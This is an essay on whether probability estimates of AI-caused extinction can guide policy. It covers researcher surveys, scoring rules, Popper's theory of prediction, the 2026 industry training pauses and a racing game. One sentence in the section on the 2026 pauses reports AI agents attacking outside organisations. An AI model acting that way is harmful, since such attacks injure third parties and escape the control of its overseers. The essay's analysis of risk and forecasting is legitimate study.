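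AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a wider population of AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 replies remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The main question, which set no deadline, was how likely it was that AI progress would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers.

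| Asked | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
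| May–June 2026 | Expert panel, assuming slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel, assuming rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The rows give probabilities for different outcomes. People could survive disempowerment, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion alive. Carlsmith's estimate was for yet another outcome by 2070.

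Opinion also changed less than the doubling of AI Impacts' median suggests. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in the journal version of the 2023 survey, reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In the later survey, 51% did so across all wordings combined. Because people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people near the middle change their answers.

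### Wording and samples

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the way AI Impacts framed the extinction question in 2023. AI Impacts admits in its *FAQ* that framing affects answers, and says it asks similar questions in several ways to find out how much. For example, researchers in its survey gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 when asked instead when all occupations could be automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

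The public's answers can move much further. In one comparison connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, when the phrasing changed. Answers this sensitive to wording are unlikely to reflect settled beliefs.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recorded, before the event began, a median answer between 40% and 60% from people who had chosen to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it drew names from. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetings of effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about AI.

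A published percentage is sometimes a prediction of other forecasters' answers rather than a probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report it described in *Introducing LEAP* after critics noticed that one question had asked panellists to predict one another's answers.

Even close agreement between groups may be weak evidence that an estimate is right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to AI Impacts' question, the same as the human median. But the models learned from text that people wrote, much of it by people who had read such estimates.

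### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers, though they do not object to research on them or to probabilities for single events in general. A government that restricts what people may do must justify doing so to the people it burdens, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify any particular estimate. A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic by induction, deduction or appeal to personal judgement.

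Inductive estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether anybody can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. They grant that similarity is a matter of degree, so a rough reference class might still give us reason to think the risk is not exactly zero. But we could not use it to determine whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%.

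Deductive estimates need a reliable model, which astronomers have for asteroids but nobody has for technological progress and government. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size, so they can extrapolate to impacts too large for anyone to have observed. Data from nuclear tests help scientists work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. This is very close to a derivation in Popper's sense, except that it gives a probability instead of a certain outcome.

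Without a law, forecasters have to rely on judgement. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models of what would happen after somebody built a powerful AI. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the graph, and months of argument changed few minds. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 11 sceptical and 11 worried forecasters.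 Much of their disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

### Keeping score on extinction

We often trust people's judgement because of their record, without hearing their reasons. For extinction, scoring breaks down. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 10%. If humanity is still here in 2100, their Brier scores are:

0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.10² = 0.01

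Suppose two forecasters put the probability of human extinction at 1% and 10%, and are graded by Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. If humanity survives, the 1% forecaster does better, with a score of 0.0001 against 0.01. Extinction would give them 0.9801 and 0.81, which favors the 10% forecaster, but nobody would be alive to calculate the scores. The lower forecast therefore does better whenever anyone can check, and a forecast of zero would do best, even if 10% had been the most reasonable estimate.

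Narayanan and Kapoor worry that scoring rules can push probability estimates upward. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. This worry is sensible for rare events that people survive, but it hardly applies to extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

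They also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions could not reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

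The figure is so large mainly because the two answer different questions, so luck in the questions swamps the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. The average difference in Brier score would still be about ε³/3, where ε is the 1% floor, but the variance of the difference would be only about ε⁴/3. The number of questions needed for 95% confidence is then roughly:

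1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

Only about 800 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tournament limited to such events could detect the habit with about 800 questions. This tournament would be hard but possible to organise. It would not show whether a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods and bank failures is also good at predicting extinction from AI.

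The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so they can be scored without waiting until 2100. It works if people who try harder get closer to the truth and have no easier way to predict what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both conditions here. More effort does not help much when there is little evidence to find, and anyone entering a second tournament can start from the published medians of the first.

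### Replies

Molly Hickman of Metaculus defended the practice soon afterwards in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities for long-range and unique events can be useful for policy. A summary posted under the paper emphasizes accountability, because when people state numbers, others can track who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to prefer "30% by 2028" to "quite possibly soon", but it is a much weaker reason to put numbers on extinction itself, because those forecasts can't be scored until it is too late to use the result.

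Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. On a Bayesian view, a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, and people can have degrees of belief about anything, with or without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they deny only that such a belief gives other people a reason to share it.

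A different reply is that decisions require some estimate anyway. Suppose a government would restrict AI development if it thought the risk was 5% but not if it thought the risk was 0.1%. If it decides not to restrict development, it has acted as though the risk was closer to 0.1%, even if no official wrote a number down. The reply is correct that refusing to estimate does not avoid the problem, but needing an estimate does not make it more accurate.

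Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this sort themselves when they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, their blog's earlier name, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. This is a gap in the 2024 essay, which left the defence of that claim to a later one. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle is about what governments may do and has no bearing on how large the risk is.

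Neither side has changed its position much. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view of these probabilities in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered the same question about a tenth of humanity dying, and the median domain expert gave 12% by 2100 while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The 2026 panel's 2% and 10% are in the same range, although AI improved enormously in between. The tournament and the panel had different participants, so we cannot tell whether any individual changed their mind.

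### Whether success on near questions transfers

In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and its experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it that month. The groups' Brier scores were therefore about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. In September 2025 the institute published its first results on the tournament's accuracy. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and accuracy on near-term questions had no clear link to how likely people thought extinction was. The record so far gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

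The institute's newer panel has also tended to expect too little. The median expert expected AI to score 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026, and a model scored 33%, although the two figures may not refer to the same set of problems. Another of the panel's forecasts can be tested soon. In spring 2026 the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought it had an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster thought 2028. Reaching eight hours would take log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings, or less than ten months at four months per doubling, which is near the AI Futures Project's figure.

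People who underestimated progress may also have underestimated the danger, since the panel itself thinks rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100. But benchmark questions are relevant mainly to whether and when somebody will build a superintelligence. They are hardly relevant to what it would do, which is the subject of many of the deepest disagreements. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and have no insight into the goals that training produces. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point with the example of someone who has an excellent record on elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

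Questions about harm are a little more relevant to catastrophe. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. These forecasts will eventually be scored. But the panellists mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so a good score would be stronger evidence of skill at forecasting accidents and misuse than of skill at forecasting a takeover.

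### Popper's theory of propensities

Popper believed that single events have probabilities. He had earlier thought of a probability as a frequency in a long series, but changed his mind in the 1950s because of cases like this one. Suppose we throw a loaded die thousands of times and it lands on six in a quarter of the throws, but we substitute a fair die for two or three throws somewhere in the series. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still about 1/4, but the chance of a six on each throw of the fair die is 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the conditions that produce an event. He called it a propensity, meaning the tendency of those conditions to bring about a certain result.

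On this theory, a catastrophe may have a definite probability under given conditions, even if it can happen only once. Two forecasters who say 1% and 10% about the same conditions cannot both be right. To find out who is closer, we would have to reproduce the conditions many times and count the results, or derive the propensity from a tested theory, as physicists derive the chance that a certain kind of atom will decay. Nobody can reproduce the conditions many times with superintelligence, and nobody has a theory from which to derive the propensity. Weaker systems can be tested, but those tests measure propensities under different conditions.

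Under the theory, forecasters must also say which conditions they mean. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because the danger exists only if people build the system, and the companies that build it also work to make it do what they want. A new drug can raise a patient's chance of surviving without changing the patient's body, and a discovery about alignment could likewise change the propensity for catastrophe overnight. An estimate for "by 2100" has to average over conditions that people have not chosen yet. The institute's scenario of rapid progress narrows these conditions, but it specifies only what AI can do by 2030, not how developers train the systems or what they let the systems control.

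## What each kind of forecast tells people to do

Readers of AI forecasts include people who build AI and people who could stop them, so a forecast may affect whether the event it predicts happens. Section 15 of *The Poverty of Historicism* distinguishes two kinds of prediction by what people can do with them.

### The typhoon and the shelter

People can prepare for the typhoon in Popper's warning but cannot stop it. They can use his technological prediction to get a result they want. For example, a shelter needs reinforced concrete supports on its north side to withstand the storm.

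A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 sounds like a typhoon warning. If superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, governments can only prepare for it. But a superintelligence, unlike a typhoon, would exist only if people funded and trained it. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is closer to a technological prediction, since it states what would happen if people built a superintelligence in a certain way. People who accept the thesis can prevent the disaster by not building one.

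According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* column, Popper approved of predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which we can test by doing B and seeing whether A happens. Strictly, this is advice, and the prediction behind it is that B leads to A. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis leads to the advice "if you want to live, don't build it", but people who follow it learn nothing about whether the thesis is true.

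Some critics think that people who hear such a conditional soon forget the "if". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) call this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase they borrow from Alfred Nordmann, in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers. Somebody describes what would follow if a technology existed, and others then demand action as though it already did. Bareis and colleagues criticise a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

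The fact that nobody has built superintelligence yet is a weak objection to safety rules, because building codes also apply to houses that nobody has built yet. The critics' more serious worry is that regulators who spend their time on superintelligence have less time for the harms AI already causes. Regulators also can't tell from the conditional prediction alone how likely anyone is to build superintelligence.

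### Rules about what people cannot do

Popper thought that every law of nature can be stated as a prohibition, like the proverb that you can't carry water in a sieve. The law of conservation of energy becomes "You cannot build a perpetual motion machine". His Amsterdam address, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), gives the second law of thermodynamics as "You cannot build a machine which is 100 per cent efficient".

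He offered similar rules for society. One was that you cannot raise workers' real income without raising productivity, although transferring money from shareholders to workers would seem to raise it. Another was that you cannot have full employment without inflation, which he described in the address as an open question. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he said he was illustrating the form of such rules and assuming nothing about the evidence for them.

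These rules need conditions as much as any other law does. An electric heater turns all its electricity into heat, so it breaks the rule about efficiency as Popper worded it. The second law limits engines that turn heat into work, and the limit is exact:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvins and releases it at 300 can turn at most 62.5% of the heat into work. Engineers can also use the formula to see how to raise the limit, for example with hotter steam.

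The claim about AI can take the same form:

You cannot build superintelligence by present methods and keep control of it.

This is logically equivalent to saying that anyone who builds superintelligence by present methods will lose control of it. The new wording adds no evidence, but it makes clear how much a defender has to show, because the rule excludes every way of using present methods, including ways that nobody has tried. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining its design, because conservation of energy applies to every design. No tested principle covers every way of training an AI, so a defender has to argue separately against each proposal, such as having weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. A list of failures is not enough either, since every attempt at powered flight in an aeroplane before 1903 had also failed.

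A weaker rule is much easier to defend, namely that nobody who builds superintelligence by present methods can have good reason to think they will keep control. It requires only that nobody has such a reason yet, and it may be all a government needs. An inspector can refuse to open a bridge if the builders cannot show that it will stand, even without proof that it will collapse.

Neither rule forbids building a superintelligence. Popper held that engineering can show only whether our aims are achievable and compatible, not which aims to choose. Someone who accepts the stronger rule can give up building superintelligence, look for other methods, or give up control. To rule out giving up control, we must also assume that losing it would be disastrous and that we want to avoid the disaster.

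### Easing the birthpangs

Marx wrote that even a society that has discovered the law of its own movement cannot skip a stage of its development, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Popper thought this left room for action, and he noted that many historicists were eager for it. But they considered action reasonable only if it helped the coming change along, which he called a peculiar kind of fatalism. Some historicists went further and defined the morally good as whatever is ahead of its time, so every coming change had to be an improvement.

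Sam Altman's 2021 essay has much the same structure. Fisher and Severini quote its prediction of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Altman proposed taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to all adult citizens, so governments would share out the benefits of a change they could not prevent. The tax might still be a good idea if the change were preventable. Fisher and Severini read Mustafa Suleyman as another believer in inevitability, but he fits the pattern less well because his 2023 book proposes ten steps towards containing the technology.

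Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This reasoning is conditional, but its condition is the historicist's premise that powerful AI will come whatever people do. If the arrival of powerful AI depends partly on how many companies are trying to build it, adding another company may make it arrive sooner.

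Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. People who are sure that somebody will build AGI have a strong reason to be first. Fisher and Severini hope that governments and companies will feel freer to act once they see how hard predictions of inevitability are to justify. This may overstate the importance of the belief, since a company that only thinks a rival might build AGI already has a reason to race.

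### Forecasts that change their object

Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. In the legend, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, so his father abandons him as a baby. Oedipus later kills his father without recognizing him.

Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning about superintelligence, but in February 2023 Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

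In the argument Popper made on the historicists' behalf, this effect rules out a precise calendar of future social events. If the calendar says a share price will rise for three days and then fall, everyone will sell on the third day, and the price will fall a day early. *An epistemic free-riding problem?* (2004) quotes from the same part of the book that the social scientist's influence on society "destroys" the objectivity of what he says. The paper treats this as Popper's own view, although he was stating the historicists' argument. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that Popper never resolved the inconsistencies the effect creates in his work, especially for the principle that all sciences are fundamentally one.

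But a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. The economist Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every ten percentage points in a published forecast lead to precautions that cut the risk by six points. If p is the published forecast, the risk becomes:

r = 0.40 − 0.6p

A forecaster who publishes 40% will be wrong, because the risk then falls to 16%. The only accurate forecast is 25%, because publishing it reduces the risk to 25%. Nobody knows the real formula for AI, but the example shows that forecasts can in principle be accurate even when publishing them changes the risk.

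It also shows why a forecaster might want to exaggerate, since publishing 40% leaves the world safer than publishing the accurate 25%. A conditional forecast avoids this conflict because the forecaster can truthfully say that the risk is 40% if nobody takes precautions, and this remains true after people take them.

Hong (2022), in *Predictions Without Futures*, worries instead that predictions about technology close off choices because they present social problems only as matters for calculation and control. In passages quoted by the blog post *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022), Hong argues that such predictions can have this effect without coming true. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, promised truly intelligent machines by the 1970s, and similar promises have continued since. People who expect a breakthrough to solve a problem soon feel less need to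 deal with it now.

The blog post applies this to AI catastrophe and remarks that no foreclosure is more absolute than an apocalypse. That is true of an unconditional prophecy that everyone will die, which leaves nothing to choose, but "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" draws attention to a choice. Hong's argument is also about how people use predictions, and a prediction that helps somebody raise money may still be correct.

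### Warnings that people heed

If governments ban superintelligence because they believe Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody will find out whether building it would have killed everyone. Supporters might say the ban saved the world, and opponents might say there was never any danger. Humanity's survival would not show who was right, because both sides expect people to survive if nobody builds it.

Scientists can still judge whether a warning was correct after people have heeded it, if they know the relevant scientific laws. In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated what would have happened if governments had never controlled chlorofluorocarbons. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Nobody will observe that outcome, but the team derived it from chemistry and physics that scientists have tested in other ways.

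We can also test a warning by looking at places that did less about it. Programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong, perhaps because the repairs worked. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that the worst warnings were exaggerated.

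Neither method works well for superintelligence, because no tested model can simulate a world in which somebody built it, and a country that ignored the warning might kill everyone else too. Researchers can still test the premises on weaker systems, and could continue to do so under a ban that allowed those systems.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the claim that AI development is unstoppable. After AI agents attacked outside organisations during the summer, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume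 only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Unlike Marx, who wanted to shorten the birthpangs, Amodei wants the change to take longer. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable can still want to slow it down, just as people who cannot stop a typhoon would still like more time to prepare.

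President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

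The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work while its rivals carry on, but not that every company can stop for years. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced one on 30 September. METR's October assessment found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, though a month was too little time for the essay to have had much effect. Trump's refusal is also poor evidence that nobody can slow AI down, because he declined to use powers he has.

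### Whether competition leaves a choice

Many people think companies and countries have no real choice but to keep developing AI, because whoever stops will be overtaken. Anthropic's policy gives this view some support. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

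A simple game illustrates the argument and its assumptions. Two developers each decide whether to race or pause. The table gives one developer's payoffs, first if racing is safe and then if it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, an outcome the developer values at −20. In the second pair of columns, the chance is assumed to be the same whether one developer races or both do.

| This developer | Safe: rival pauses | Safe: rival races | 10% risk: rival pauses | 10% risk: rival races |
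|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Races | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

If racing is safe, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, even though they would prefer a mutual pause. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, each developer still does better by racing if its rival races, but does better by pausing if it can trust its rival to pause too.

Whether developers race therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Someone certain that it would kill its builders would gain nothing by building it first. Those who race must think they have a fair chance of controlling it, or that the danger will be about as great if they stay out. The assumption of equal risk also matters, because if a second racer made a catastrophe much more likely, pausing could be better even when the rival raced.

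"Competition leaves no choice" can be a law, a trend or a prophecy, depending on what the speaker means. It could mean that developers will keep racing if they expect large rewards for being first, think the danger is small, and can neither check on one another nor punish anyone who breaks an agreement. This is a conditional prediction like Popper's about the black market, and economists can test similar predictions in experiments and other industries. It could also mean only that AI companies have mostly raced so far, which is a trend. It becomes a prophecy if the speaker adds, without deriving it from anything, that nobody will ever change the conditions that keep developers racing.

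Governments have sometimes changed such conditions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although each had military reasons to continue. They could detect one another's explosions from a distance, but a training run in a data centre is harder to detect and tell apart from other computing, so an agreement on AI would need better means of inspection. The United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents on 25 September 2026, but it does not let either country check what the other is training.

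The conditional version of the argument also yields a rule of the kind Popper recommended: you cannot get rivals to stop for long unless each can check that the others have stopped. If this is true, people who want a lasting pause should work on inspection as well as on persuading developers that the danger is real.
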